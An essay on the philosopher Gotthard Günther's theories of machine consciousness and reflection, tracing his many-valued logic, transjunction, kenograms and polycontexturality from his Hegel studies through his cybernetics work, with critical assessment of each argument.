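# Gotthard Günther on machine consciousness and the logic of reflection

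## From Hegel to cybernetics: Günther's second kind of machine, 1933–1955

Gotthard Günther (1900–1984) was a German philosopher who spent most of his life trying to build a formal logic that could represent thinking subjects as well as the things they think about. He started from the philosophy of G. W. F. Hegel and, after emigrating to the United States, pursued the problem in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which was then only a few years old. His best-known book, *Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen* ("The Consciousness of Machines"), came out in 1957, and he later worked on the logic itself at the University of Illinois. But he had already set out much of his thinking about machines in two shorter pieces of 1952 and 1955, which are hard to understand without the Hegel he studied as a student.

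### From Silesia to Massachusetts

Günther described his life in "Selbstdarstellung im Spiegel Amerikas", his chapter of *Philosophie in Selbstdarstellungen* (1975), by Günther, von Hildebrand and colleagues. Like most autobiographies, it probably makes his life look more orderly than it was. As a schoolboy in Silesia he found a book by the theologian Karl Heim in his father's library. Heim held that philosophy was over because philosophers had asked every question open to a subject that stands back from the world, and had given every possible answer. Günther thought Heim was partly right. He later concluded that the logic philosophers had relied on since Aristotle was exhausted, but that a wider logic would give philosophy plenty to do. At university he began with Sanskrit, Pali and classical Chinese, but found that Asian philosophy lacked the exactness he wanted, and turned to the West.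 The philosopher Eduard Spranger then persuaded him that to make progress he had to go beyond Kant to Hegel.

His first book, *Grundzüge einer neuen Theorie des Denkens in Hegels Logik* ("Outlines of a New Theory of Thinking in Hegel's Logic"), appeared in 1933. It argues that the tradition from Aristotle to German idealism wrongly supposed it already possessed the whole range of human rationality, and that Hegel had touched on further dimensions in his treatment of mediation, the way opposed terms become what they are through each other. Günther thought nobody would understand Hegel until someone made this other rationality exact. The philosopher Nicolai Hartmann asked him at the time whether the title was deliberately ambiguous about whose theory it was, Hegel's or Günther's. It was, and more than forty years later Günther still could not separate his own share from Hegel's. When he cites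 Hegel in support of a claim about machines, the idea may therefore be partly his own.

Günther, whose wife, Marie Günther-Hendel, was Jewish, left Germany after a short assistantship at Leipzig. The sources disagree slightly on the dates. By his own account, he went to South Africa in 1937, taught for two years at Stellenbosch and entered the United States in 1940. Kaehr (2003) notes in *Cyberphilosophy* that Marie had meanwhile founded a free school in Italy. In a short biography also printed there, Eberhard von Goldammer writes that Günther followed her out of Germany only in 1938. Günther may have left in 1937, spent some months in Italy and started at Stellenbosch in 1938, which would reconcile most of these accounts, but this is a guess.

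In America he taught at Colby College in Maine, came to loathe teaching twelve hours a week, and moved to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he worked mainly in Harvard's Widener Library. Around 1945 he took up many-valued logic, in which a statement can have some value other than true or false. Mathematicians had known how to calculate with such systems since about 1920, but they could not say what the extra values meant. With three variables, there are 256 possible functions if each variable has two values, and 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987, if each has three. Günther thought it hopeless to interpret that many functions as degrees of possibility or probability, and decided that working out what the values meant required a philosopher. From 1952 the Bollingen Foundation supported him for about nine years.

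### Two values, and a self that does not fit them

Classical or two-valued logic, which Günther also calls Aristotelian, rests on three axioms: A is A (identity); A and not-A are never both true (non-contradiction); and either A or not-A is true, with no third value (excluded middle). Negation swaps the two values, and a second negation swaps them back. Günther often showed how much of Western thought has this structure. If we call the world positive, God becomes a mere nothing; if we call God positive, the world becomes mere appearance. We can keep exchanging the two forever without arriving at anything new.

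The axiom of identity, that a thing is what it is, suits a stone, which need do nothing to stay what it is. On Hegel's account, a self has its identity by distinguishing itself from what it is thinking about and then returning to itself. Hegel calls this return reflection, and Günther calls whatever cannot do it irreflexive. Günther would accept that classical logic can handle the sentence "Anna is thinking of herself", which is true or false like any other. He objects that the logic can treat Anna only as one more object, while the "I" that does the thinking follows laws of its own.

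Günther found a second vocabulary for the same thing in cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had named. Its central notion is feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and then measures the effect of doing so. The other notion is information, which Wiener said is "not matter or energy". Günther quotes this remark but goes further, adding that information means contents of consciousness, or sense. Engineers measure information statistically and ignore its meaning, so Günther was asking for more than they were when he spoke of machines that deliver information.

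### The "second" machine

In 1952 Günther published a German edition of *I, Robot*, Isaac Asimov's collection of robot stories, with his own long commentary, *Die "zweite" Maschine* ("The 'Second' Machine"). The commentary starts with tools. An ape that picks up a stick has merely lengthened its arm. A person who slides a lever under a boulder has set up a ratio between a long arm and a short one, and that ratio is a piece of human intelligence now at work in the world. Günther therefore considers a tool half nature and half mind, and he reads the history of technology as its gradual separation from both. Steel and synthetics separate it from natural materials. It also comes to need less human involvement. People handle a tool and operate a machine, but a thermostat needs only occasional maintenance.

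Günther calls all machines of this line Archimedean, after the principle of the lever. They have moving parts and deliver work, and in that respect he sees no difference between a Rolls-Royce and a log used as a roller. Their model is the human arm, whose motion is repeated in the piston, connecting rod and crankshaft of an engine. An electrical transformer, by contrast, consists of two coils of wire and a piece of iron, and nothing in it moves in the ordinary sense. The same is true of the transistor, which Bell Laboratories had developed a few years earlier. The human brain also works without levers. Günther therefore conceives a trans-classical machine, modeled on the brain, that produces information and whose task is to steer the Archimedean machines.

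Günther illustrates what he means by producing information with the example of a driver in city traffic. Under the traffic code, green means go. The light turns green, but cars still fill the crossing, so the driver brakes. The code supplied a guideline but did not contain that decision, and the driver's brain produced the information that the situation required. By that standard, the transformer and the transistor are trans-classical in how they work but not in what they deliver. The calculating machines of the day also fail, because they only transform information that someone has given them. Günther states flatly that no machine yet came close to the idea.

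Much of Günther's argument depends on this distinction between transforming information and producing it, but he gives no test for it. One could describe the driver as transforming two pieces of information, the green light and the blocked crossing, into pressure on a pedal. Günther partly recognizes the difficulty, since he admits that he exaggerates in saying the code supplies no information at all. He also says that producing one's own information presupposes consciousness. On those terms, anyone who built a machine that braked at the blocked crossing would have to either call it conscious or deny that it had produced information.

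So the question becomes whether engineers can build consciousness, and his answer depends on separating consciousness from self-consciousness. People coming round from chloroform are aware of things before they are aware of being someone; newborn children have experiences but no "I", and animals presumably never get one. For this simple consciousness he sketches a design:

- One subsystem perceives, remembers and counts.
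- A second, running on classical logic, ties the results to single objects, so that scattered data about a crocodile become the concept of a crocodile.
- A third, running on a many-valued logic, takes in what passes between those two, changes its meaning and feeds it back.

Günther thinks awareness would arise where the altered information returns. The robot would think about the outside world and know nothing of its own mechanisms or logic. He calls it a hundred-per-cent extravert that could never write a book on how it thinks, as Aristotle did.

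Günther argues that such a machine would be aware because an event happens once all its conditions are met. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether his list of conditions is complete. He offers little support for the list beyond the remark that nobody has managed to imagine consciousness as anything except information that refers back to itself in altered form.

Günther argues on logical grounds that a robot can never be self-conscious. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski had argued that one can speak exactly about a language only in a higher language, called a metalanguage. The designer of a robot brain must therefore use a higher language than the one the robot thinks in. But a language with words like "I" and "self" is already of the highest order, so if a robot understood those words, its designer would have no metalanguage in which to design it. The designer and the robot would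 then be intellectual equals, which Günther dismisses as "absurd".

The robot's "I" lies in the engineer. In building the machine, the engineer turned consciousness into action, and the machine turns part of that action back into consciousness. Günther therefore concludes that the robot has no consciousness "of its own". Readers who take him for an early believer in conscious machines tend to miss how much he retracts here.

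### "Soul and Machine"

Three years later, in *Seele und Maschine* (1955), Günther approached the matter through the word "reflection", which he says has three meanings: the physical image in a mirror, a thought, and thinking as a process, the subject or "soul". Machines interest him because they seem to be moving along this series. A classical machine mirrors the working rhythm of the arm, and he identifies this mirroring with Hegel's "reflection-in-other". For a machine that goes further, he turns to the mathematician John von Neumann's design for one that reproduces itself. It carries a "tail" holding a complete description of the machine. A mechanical brain converts the description into instructions, the working part carries them out, and the machine then copies the tail and attaches the copy to its offspring. Günther says that the meaning of the symbols in the tail is a part of the machine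 that is no longer physical, and that the brain regulates the relation between that meaning and the body. He sees this as a "rudimentary image" of Hegel's definition of conscious being, a reflection that includes both itself and its relation to what is other.

If the tail also contains random elements, each generation can differ from the last, and people may eventually face machines that they neither built nor designed and do not fully understand. Günther welcomes this possibility, but it fits badly with what he had written in 1952. Von Neumann's machine holds a full description of itself and builds its own equal, which is very close to what Günther had called absurd. Copying a mechanism may still differ from designing a mind, but relying on that difference greatly weakens the argument from metalanguages, which was supposed to follow from the mere fact that makers must describe what they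 make.

He also deals quickly with spontaneity. Using a calculation by the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, Günther argues that a machine would need only thirty-five two-way switches to match a person who changed their pattern of behaviour ten times a second for seventy years and never repeated one. The arithmetic is correct, since seventy years at that rate come to about 22 billion changes and thirty-five switches have about 34 billion settings. From this he infers that predictable and unpredictable spontaneity differ only in degree. But a simple counter with thirty-five binary digits would also run for seventy years at that rate without repeating itself, and anyone could predict its every step.

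Most of the essay concerns what people should say about such machines. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had said of his design for a chess-playing machine that one must either admit that it thinks or redefine thinking. Günther replies that it is senseless to ask whether a machine "has" consciousness until one has settled what "has" means, since a self does not have thoughts in the way grass has its green colour. He asks instead whether a machine might one day respond so intelligently that people feel compelled to interpret it as conscious. He denies that this would deprive anyone of a soul, because the self transfers to machines only the forms of thinking it no longer identifies with, and discovers deeper ones in doing so. He calls human inwardness "inexhaustible" but gives no argument that the self will always find deeper forms.

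### Science fiction, America and Max Bense

Günther first worked out these ideas around robot stories partly because of who would publish him. After philosophical journals unanimously rejected his paper on many-valued logic, he published a looser version, "The Logical Parallax", in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in November 1953. The magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, became a friend of more than twenty years. In 1954 Campbell ran further pieces in which Günther used many-valued logic to analyse space and time as they bear on interstellar travel.

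Günther also had a deeper reason. An American anthology he came across by chance in the 1940s had convinced him that American science fiction was different from Jules Verne's and held a key to understanding the country. Castella (2007), in *Gotthard Günther*, connects this with pragmatism. European philosophers could appeal to a sense of what is evident because they shared a long history, but people outside that history had no reason to trust it. An idea could convince them if someone could, at least in principle, build it. Americans began with technology, the last product of European metaphysics. On the same principle, Günther had argued in 1952 that human beings understand only what they make, so they must try to construct consciousness in order to understand it. He therefore read the thinking robot as an attempt by Americans to get rid of the classical forms of thought by banishing them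 into a machine.

Günther nevertheless criticises Asimov's robots as too clever. He argues that they would need three feedback loops running through logics of three, four and five values, and that nobody can imagine what one would think in the last two. He agrees with Asimov's main theme, that a conscious machine needs a moral code and could not even be built without one. But he rejects the final story, in which robots take over the direction of history, and attributes it to an American habit of seeing history as a factory manager sees production. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one short story. German readers had little chance to judge for themselves because, as Kaehr reports, the publisher had to withdraw the 1952 science-fiction series. Günther's longer study of America's place in history, *Die amerikanische Apokalypse* ("The American Apocalypse"), was published only in 2000, sixteen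 years after his death.

In Germany the philosopher Max Bense was also trying to apply the idea of information outside engineering. According to Castella, Bense adopted Shannon's information theory, treated information as negative entropy (order, as opposed to the physical drift towards disorder), and divided the world's processes into physical and aesthetic ones. He wanted an impersonal and, ideally, measurable theory of art. By that kind of measure, a calculating machine of the 1950s already handles information as fully as anything else does, and nobody needs to ask who is calculating. For Günther, that question was the important one. In 1952 he described even the most modern calculators as "dead as a stone" because he found no subject in them.

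## The argument of "Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen", 1957

Günther (1957), in *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen*, argues that engineers could build a machine that carries out real processes of reflection, but that it would not be a self like ours. The book began as a lecture he gave in Hamburg in the winter of 1955–56 and then in Stuttgart. He wrote a more technical second part in Chicago in the spring of 1956. German writers on technology were mostly gloomy at the time. According to Mikhailovsky (2024), in *Gotthard Günther's "Consciousness of Machines" and the New Technocratic Paradigm in Germany*, Martin Heidegger considered cybernetics a curse on European humanity, while Günther saw it as a new chance.

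### Three components instead of two

In the classical picture, everything is either object or subject, so whatever is not a thing must belong to the mind. Philosophers had therefore long counted memory, learning, decision and intelligence as mental. By the 1950s, engineers were building mechanisms that remembered and learned, at least in a sense they could measure. Günther builds on Wiener's remark that information is not matter or energy, adding that it is not mind or subjectivity either. He concludes that reality needs three components: the object, the process of reflection (where information belongs) and the subject.

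Günther keeps the concept of the subject for a reason he takes from Ashby. You can persuade a dreamer that the whole scene was a dream, but not that nobody was dreaming it.

The step from "neither matter nor mind" to "a third component of equal rank" is weaker. In the second edition Günther borrows another example from Ashby, a circle that stays the same whether it is drawn in chalk or pencil. This shows that a shape does not depend on a particular material. But a drawn circle is still the shape of some material, and few people would list shapes beside things and selves as a third part of reality. Information could likewise be a pattern that objects have, and then two components would be enough.

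Günther's rule for what moves out of the subject into the middle region is that whatever engineers can reproduce in a model was never purely spiritual. He stresses that only the part they can build moves over. For example, information theorists equate the amount of information with the sender's freedom to choose among messages, and he warns against taking this for the whole of human freedom. Kronthaler (2014), in *anmerkungen zu »Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen« und zu seinem Autor Gotthard Günther*, considers the rule a gain, since anything people can split off into a machine cannot be their real inner nature.

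But no machine could count against a rule like this. If engineers mechanized something that everyone had attributed to the soul, Günther would reply that it had never belonged there. And although an adding machine shows that addition can happen without a mind, it does not show that a child adds without one.

### It, I and Thou

Two-valued logic cannot tell a stone's identity from a self's, which was Günther's old complaint. With three components, Günther can form three pairs, and he treats each pair as an identity of its own:

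- Being-identity joins object and process and leaves out the subject. It is the identity of a thing, the It.
- Reflection-identity joins process and subject and leaves out the object. It is the identity each of us has in private, the I.
- Transcendental identity joins object and subject and leaves out the process. It is the identity of another person, the Thou.

The Thou is another person, to whom we grant an inner life like our own. We meet other people as bodies in the world and cannot do their thinking for them, so the process of reflection is the component we lack in their case. Günther found the idea in the philosopher J. G. Fichte, who had written that the concept of the Thou arises from uniting the It and the I.

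If every subject were of the same kind, you could learn about other people by looking deeply enough into yourself. Günther says that utopians have always done this, finding in their own hearts the rules everyone else should live by. He thinks introspection always favours a person's own inner life, and that people who want to understand each other should instead build a model of subjectivity out in the world, where it is equally familiar and foreign to all of them. This is probably the most attractive idea in the book, and it does not depend on three-valued logic.

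The three pairs are less well supported. Günther admits that forming three pairs from three components proves nothing until each pair has an interpretation. But his interpretation of the It already includes the process of reflection. A classical thing was a mere object, and a reader who thinks stones do not reflect has no reason yet to accept the new definition.

He also holds that machine and self approach each other without limit but never meet. The self can transfer more and more of its thinking to mechanisms, and mechanisms can become more and more like minds, but a mechanical brain never becomes an I. Günther calls what lies between them a "middle beyond". It is as unreachable as the thing in itself, or as the self's own inwardness, for which he coins the word "introscendence". He offers no proof that the two never meet, and their continual approach doesn't establish it, since two curves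 that keep getting closer may eventually cross. One useful consequence of his claim is that it sets no finite limit on what a machine might one day do.

### The three-valued table

In the second part Günther tries to put the same thought into logic. He assigns a value to each component: I for the irreflexive object, R for reflection, and D for double reflection, the subject that reflects on the opposition of I and R. (The value I has nothing to do with the pronoun, which stands in quotation marks from here on.)

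When two statements differ in truth value, "and" gives false and "or" gives true, so we can think of each as a rule for choosing between two values. Günther's function p Δ q is a rule for choosing among three. It gives R for I and R, D for R and D, and I for I and D, a circular order like that of rock, paper, scissors. The function p ∇ q gives the other value in each case. The three identities reappear as pairs of values, with I/R as the It, R/D as the "I" and I/D as the Thou.

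| Cell | p | q | p Δ q | p ∇ q | Systems that contain the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | I | I | I | It, Thou |
| 2 | I | R | R | I | It |
| 3 | I | D | I | D | Thou |
| 4 | R | I | R | I | It |
| 5 | R | R | R | R | It, "I" |
| 6 | R | D | D | R | "I" |
| 7 | D | I | I | D | Thou |
| 8 | D | R | D | R | "I" |
| 9 | D | D | D | D | "I", Thou |

Read downwards, the values of p Δ q are I R I R R D I D D. If all reflection belonged to persons, the "I" and the Thou would be enough, but they fill only seven of the nine cells. Only the It can fill the other two, cells 2 and 4, and both contain R. Günther infers that some reflection belongs to neither the "I" nor the Thou and has its place in objects.

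The gaps do not support this. Each cell with two different inputs belongs to exactly one system, and each pair of different values comes in two orders, so leaving out any system empties two cells. Without the "I", cells 6 and 8 are missing, and without the "Thou", cells 3 and 7. This is true of every function of two variables on three values, whatever its entries. The gaps show that two of the pairs cannot fill the table without the third, but they do not show what the pairs stand for.

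The R in the gaps raises a further problem. Günther works through only p Δ q, for reasons of space. If he had used p ∇ q, which he introduces as its equal, cells 2 and 4 would both have contained I. The same reasoning would then have shown that what belongs to objects alone is irreflexive, which is the classical view. His conclusion therefore depends on the interpretation, which he had settled when he defined the It as object plus process.

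Each pair of values can follow either "and" or "or", which gives eight possible functions. Six of them rank the three values from top to bottom, and only Δ and ∇ run in a circle. Günther chose these two because he believed that in classical logic being always ranks above thought, and he saw in the circle what Hegel had meant by calling the mediation of thought "absolute". One drawback is that grouping now matters, as it never does with ordinary "and". (I Δ R) Δ D comes to D, while I Δ (R Δ D) comes to I, so reasoning from three statements with Δ would need a further rule.

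Günther also argues from communication. When one person speaks to another, reflection in the speaker becomes a series of measurable signals, which become reflection again in the listener. He concludes that objective being must itself be able to change between irreflexive and reflexive. But both changes take place in the speaker and the listener, and a telephone wire between them only has to carry the signal.

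### The consciousness analogy

Günther draws on theology to describe what a machine with such reflection would be. For Augustine, human consciousness is an analogy of God's, similar to it but lower in rank. Günther restates this in logical terms. Divine logic has one value because thought and being coincide in God. Human thought needs two values because people think by distinguishing themselves from what they are not. An analogy therefore repeats how its prototype works, but with an additional value. If people can now think with three values, perhaps they can make something that is related to them as they are related to God. Such a machine would respond to the meaning of what its maker told it, as believers respond to commandments, rather than merely react to causes.

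Günther sees why this might offend. Under classical logic the human being is an analogy of God and the robot an analogy of the human being, so the robot becomes an analogy of God by way of humanity. He calls that blasphemy, without softening the word. Classical thinkers placed a second rational subject either above us, as God or an angel, or beside us, as another person. They had no place for a rational being below us that we had made ourselves.

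Günther tries to escape the charge of blasphemy by arranging I, R and D in a circle, so that no ranking runs from God down to the robot. But he introduced the analogy as a relation between higher and lower, and even allowed that the distance between human and mechanical consciousness might be infinite. He needs that ranking to keep the machine from being one of us, which conflicts with his answer to the charge. He does offer a version that distinguishes the two without ranking them, in which reflection is joined to D in the self, while engineers would join it to I in the machine. However, this version gives up most of the purpose of the comparison with God.

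According to Günther, animals do not fill the lower place, because people did not create them and cannot copy them by design. People and animals are also related through evolution. He connects this point with the homunculus, the alchemists' artificial little man, and discusses the homunculus and the robot in an appendix. (Mikhailovsky dates the appendix to 1963, but Günther's preface to the 1963 edition names two other appendices as the new ones.) A homunculus would be an artificial organism, and nature has already produced thinking beings through organisms. The builder of a robot looks for a second route, which starts from the elementary forms of matter and does not pass through life. Günther says it is still an open question whether such a route exists.

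### Gaps in causality

Günther grants that a coffee mill cannot think, because natural laws determine everything it does and leave no room for reasons. But an object whose causal determination had gaps filled by meaningful motives "would have 'consciousness'" and think. He looks for such gaps at the subatomic level, where probability replaces strict causation and where, according to the physicist Werner Heisenberg, the world cannot be sharply divided into subject and object. Günther concludes that at this level the laws of things no longer differ in principle from the laws of thought, so nothing prevents engineers from teaching matter to think.

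Digital computers developed in another direction. A transistor depends on quantum physics, but engineers design the circuit so that each switch is reliably on or off. Given the same program, starting state and inputs, the machine is meant to do the same thing every time. If a stray particle flips a bit, designers treat it as a fault and add error correction to undo it. Programs that need random numbers usually calculate them from a starting number. The abilities computers have gained since 1957 therefore come from deterministic switching and not from gaps.

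The proposal also faces a difficulty because quantum theory fixes how often each outcome occurs. If motives changed those frequencies, the machine would violate the physics Günther relies on, but if they didn't, it is hard to see how they could reliably steer a machine towards sensible behaviour.

The passage also fits badly with the end of the second part, where Günther insists that a mechanical brain remains an analogy and "is" not a consciousness in the sense in which ours is. One could reconcile the two by pointing to the quotation marks around "consciousness". Elsewhere he says only that we would be under psychological pressure to interpret the machine's behaviour as conscious, which is a claim about us. But the gaps are supposed to be in the object and the motives to direct it from within, so it has more than the appearance of consciousness. His better defence is the distinction he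 drew in 1952 between consciousness and self-consciousness. He repeats in 1957 that nobody is claiming to build human self-consciousness into a mechanism, so he could grant the machine awareness and deny it only a self, though "analogy" would then be a rather misleading word for what it has.

### The 1963 edition

Günther later made the gaps in causation unnecessary. The second edition, which by Kronthaler's figures grew from 107 pages to 213, has a long new part on idealism and materialism that takes up an argument by the British cyberneticist D. M. MacKay. MacKay argues that people experience their own brains as "underspecified", meaning that their state of mind seems compatible with more than one state of the brain's parts. Without this, they could not experience themselves as free. An outside observer may regard the same brain as fully specified and therefore determined, and Günther adds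 that a scientific observer must. Both are right from their own positions, and neither can take the other's place. If someone with a fully determined brain can feel free, a thinking machine does not need gaps in its causation either.

Günther uses the same argument to settle the philosophical side of the Cold War. Dialectical materialists, the official philosophers of the Soviet bloc, held that matter comes first and produces mind. Idealists held that mind is the real nature of the world. Günther thinks the idealist is speaking as an "I", while the materialist is speaking about the Thou, the person as a body in the world. Lenin had supposed that all matter has a property of reflection. If it does, Günther sees little point in arguing over whether to call it matter, spirit or God. He compares the dispute to asking whether St Mark's in Venice is to the left or the right of the Doge's Palace,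 since the answer depends on where the speaker is standing.

This explains quite well why both sides felt so certain, but it does not show that they were saying the same thing. Whether matter existed before minds is a question about what happened, and the answer does not depend on one's viewpoint. The position was still bold at the time. Günther was working in a research programme that the US Air Force supported, and friends advised him to state his politics in the preface. He refused to do so for his own sake, but to protect his publisher he declared that he took sides only for cybernetics and that he quoted the apostle Paul and Lenin with equal seriousness.

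Günther finds a programme for cybernetics in Karl Marx's complaint that earlier materialists regarded reality only as an object to contemplate and not as human activity. He takes this to mean that people should stop merely picturing themselves in thought and construct a repetition of themselves in matter. Marx was writing about what people do, and Günther himself added the idea that the object should become a subject through this construction. In 1955 he had imagined people feeling compelled to interpret a machine as conscious, and he now adds that they would do so once it matched the human body's feats of organisation and reflection.

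In 1957 Günther classed the machine as an It, reflection joined to the object. Now he writes that engineers can rebuild the Thou, and only the Thou. This is a larger concession than it looks, because we grant a Thou an inner life. He even allows that a conscious system which is fully determined for its observers may experience itself as free. Yet he also says that in a machine, physical processes take over the role of the soul and living inwardness has come to a stop. He does not explain how both can be true of the same machine.

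Instead he again calls it meaningless to ask whether such a machine "has" consciousness, this time because one must first say which subjectivity one means, the "I" or the Thou. The comparison with Venice fails here. Whether the church is on the left depends on the observer, but the machine might have an inner life, and if it did, it would have one whoever was looking. Perhaps no outsider could ever find out. Günther himself says that we credit other people with an inner life by an act of recognition, never by observing it. That makes the question unanswerable from outside, but not meaningless.

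In the preface Günther likewise dismisses the question of whether people would still be superior to a machine with fully reflexive consciousness, calling it badly posed and saying that nobody will ever answer it. Soviet writers' passionate insistence that human beings are superior to machines amused him, since he thought it pure idealism. But in the new part he quotes the Soviet philosopher I. B. Novik, who placed the automaton permanently between nature and humanity, with nature below it "and man above it". Günther says that one can only agree without reservation. Novik's reason was that machines depend on people to set them going. Günther may have been agreeing only with this reason and not with the ranking, but he does not say so.

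## A logic for many subjects and a theory of the will, 1960–1984

Günther spent the 1960s trying to build the logic that his book on machines had only sketched. From 1961 to 1972 he worked at the Biological Computer Laboratory of the University of Illinois, where the physicist Heinz von Foerster had gathered a small group to study how living things organise themselves and whether machines could do the same. Ashby was a colleague for much of that time. The National Science Foundation sponsored Günther's first long paper from these years, and in an essay for a German sociology journal, Günther (1968) also acknowledges two research grants from the US Air Force.

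### Cubes in a box and preferences in a circle

Von Foerster had described a thought experiment with small cubes whose faces are magnetised, some with the north pole outwards and some with it inwards. If you shake them in a box where they can slide about, they join into an elaborate structure. The shaking supplies energy but no order, and von Foerster called the principle "order from noise". In *Cybernetic Ontology and Transjunctional Operations*, Günther (1962) treated each cube as a tiny two-valued logic, with north outside or inside and no third possibility. Shaking rearranges the cubes but changes nothing within them. Günther wanted a logic that similarly left true and false intact inside many small systems while arranging those systems in a larger one. The cubes are only an illustration, since a physicist can describe them perfectly well in ordinary logic, and Günther himself found it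 "rather preposterous" to credit the experiment with a subjectivity of its own.

Günther's other great influence was Warren McCulloch, an American neurophysiologist who helped show in the 1940s that networks of simplified nerve cells can carry out logical operations. In *Number and Logos*, a memoir of their friendship, Günther recalls that an acquaintance passed one of his German papers to McCulloch in 1959. After that, Günther stopped at McCulloch's house on his yearly trip to New Hampshire, and they sometimes talked for most of the night.

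In 1945 McCulloch had written a paper about circular preferences, as when an animal prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. He showed that a network of just six neurons could produce them. Such preferences look muddled if all values must lie on one scale with a highest good at the top, but McCulloch regarded the circle as a richer kind of order, which he called a heterarchy, in contrast to a hierarchy. In *Heterarchy*, von Goldammer, Paul and Newbury (2003) credit him with bringing the notion into science. Günther had already used a circular order in his three-valued table of 1957, before the two men met, so McCulloch probably gave him a name for it and an example from physiology, but not the idea.

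Günther admits that he cannot cleanly separate his later ideas from McCulloch's, and claims as fully his own only his ideas up to the 1962 paper. Even this claim slightly overstates his independence, because he credits von Foerster in that paper's acknowledgements with the change in his theory of logical patterns and with several of the sentences.

### Rejecting the alternative

The digit 5 can stand for five, fifty or five hundred, depending on its place in a number. Günther's place-value logic treats the pair of true and false in a similar way. A system with the values 1, 2 and 3 contains three pairs, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3, and he reads each pair as a complete two-valued logic at its own place. Four values give six of these logics, and m values give m(m − 1)/2. The additional values help to mark the place at which someone is deciding between true and false, rather than standing for further kinds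 of truth. This suits a world of many subjects, each of whom thinks in ordinary logic but from a position that nobody else can occupy.

Whereas "and" and "or" always pick one of the values on offer, Günther's new operation, transjunction, can turn both down and return a third. With T for true and F for false, the simplest case looks like this:

| p | q | p or q | p and q | Transjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
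| T | T | T | T | T |
| T | F | T | F | 3 |
| F | T | T | F | 3 |
| F | F | F | F | F |

All three operations give the same result when the inputs agree. When the inputs differ, only transjunction rejects the choice between them. A court that has to find a defendant guilty or not guilty can similarly reject that choice by ruling that it has no jurisdiction.

Günther believes that this is the only formal meaning words like "subject" or "consciousness" can have. An object either has a property or lacks it. A subject who considers that alternative stands apart from both sides. He finds the same idea in the Upanishads, where the soul is "not this, not that", and in an Algonquin description of a subject as "that which has cast itself adrift". He also distinguishes degrees of rejection. A thought rejects the alternative only in part, because it takes its content from the object but is not identical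 with it. A subject rejects the alternative completely, as in the table. Self-consciousness also rejects it completely, but with two different values, 3 and 4, so it can reject the world and also step back from its own rejecting.

Günther holds that a cyberneticist who calls a system subjective should mean only that its behaviour has the logical structure of transjunction, and need not ask what a subject is in itself. This makes the term precise but perhaps too broad. A simple circuit that compares two signals and lights a warning lamp when they differ behaves exactly as the last column of the table requires, and hardly anyone would want to call it a subject.

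Günther's own formulas raise a related difficulty. He constructs full three-valued transjunction from "and", "or" and negation, although "and" and "or" never reject anything. The rejecting value comes from negations that swap 2 with 3. He answers that it matters how one describes a subject, and that describing it by negation turns it into an object. He therefore adds a second derivation, using an operator that mirrors whole patterns. But both derivations produce the same table, so the difference between object and subject must lie in how people interpret the symbols.

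### Empty places and three kinds of number

Günther next removed the values. The column for "and" is T F F F, and the column for its negation is F T T T. Both have the same pattern, since the first place differs from the other three, which match. He called such a pattern a morphogram and the empty places that form it kenograms, from the Greek word for "empty".

Four places allow 15 morphograms. One uses a single symbol, seven use two different symbols, six use three, and one uses four. Von Foerster pointed out to Günther that these counts are Stirling numbers of the second kind. Two-valued logic can fill only the eight morphograms that use one or two symbols. Each of these can take the two values in two ways, which gives the sixteen functions found in logic textbooks. The other seven need three or four values, and Günther assigned them to subjectivity.

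The count is correct, and it neatly shows what two-valued tables cannot contain. It does not show that the missing part is the subject, because four traffic lights showing red, amber, amber and green have the same pattern as transjunction.

He later turned the patterns into numbers. McCulloch had startled him by saying that a 3 in a system that counts only up to 4 is not logically the same as a 3 in a system that counts up to 5. In the closing part of *Number and Logos* Günther gives a rule for writing numbers of this kind. Each begins with 0, and a new numeral may appear only when all the lower ones have already been used. So 0121 is allowed, but 0212 is not, because it would only repeat the same pattern. "Natural Numbers in Trans-Classic Systems", a paper of 1971, distinguishes three kinds of structure, according to how much of the pattern matters:

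- A proto-structure records only how many different symbols there are. Four places allow 4.
- A deutero-structure also records how often each symbol occurs, so that 0001 and 0011 are different. Four places allow 5.
- A trito-structure also records where the symbols stand, so that 0011 and 0101 are different as well. Four places allow 15, which are the morphograms again.

An ordinary whole number has exactly one successor, but a trito-number can continue either by repeating any symbol it already contains, which Günther calls iteration, or by adding a new one, which he calls accretion. The successors of 012, for example, are 0120, 0121, 0122 and 0123. Even the number 2 has two versions, 00 and 01, so someone who says "2" could mean either. Günther hoped that numbers open to interpretation in this way would help close the gap between the sciences and the humanities. The mathematics is sound,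 but it is hard to see how a historian, for example, would use it in calculations.

### Contextures

Other logicians had introduced third values long before Günther, but for different reasons. Jan Łukasiewicz, in Poland, was thinking of statements about the future, like Aristotle's example that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. Such a statement is neither true nor false today, so he gave it a value between the two. Adding more values between true and false produces something like degrees of probability. By 1930 Łukasiewicz had concluded that only the three-valued and the infinite-valued systems had philosophical meaning.

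Günther agreed that this was so if the extra values lay between true and false, but he placed his own outside them. Von Goldammer's sympathetic introduction, *life as polycontexturality*, describes these values as beyond true and false because they allow someone to reject a whole logical domain. On this reading, a fourth or fifth value is useful because it opens up further places. But the tables do not require this reading. If two witnesses contradict each other, a judge could write down the same 3 to mean "undecided".

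Günther needed to say what sort of domain someone could reject. In *Life as Poly-Contexturality*, Günther (1973) calls it a contexture, a domain with a completely uniform background and with limits set by the most general form of the law of excluded middle. Two-valued logic applies without restriction inside it. He contrasts this with an ordinary context, such as the one marked off by "The defendant is guilty or not guilty." That alternative also leaves no middle, but it concerns only legal matters, whereas the alternative of being and nothingness is as wide as any we can think of.

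By this standard, the court that declines jurisdiction stays within classical logic, because the claim that it has no jurisdiction is either true or false. Everyday examples make transjunction easy to understand, but they seem to be rejections within one contexture. The interesting cases must be those that classical logic cannot recast as a claim that is true or false.

Günther says that for Aristotle the universe is "mono-contextural", meaning that everything belongs to the single domain of being and anything outside it is nothing. This leaves no room in the world for whoever is thinking about it, so philosophers moved the thinker to a realm beyond the world. In Günther's alternative, polycontexturality, reality consists of many contextures, none of which contains all the others. My thinking and yours would each be a complete domain of true and false, and neither would be an item inside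 the other. According to von Goldammer, the smallest complete system of this type has four places and six two-valued contextures.

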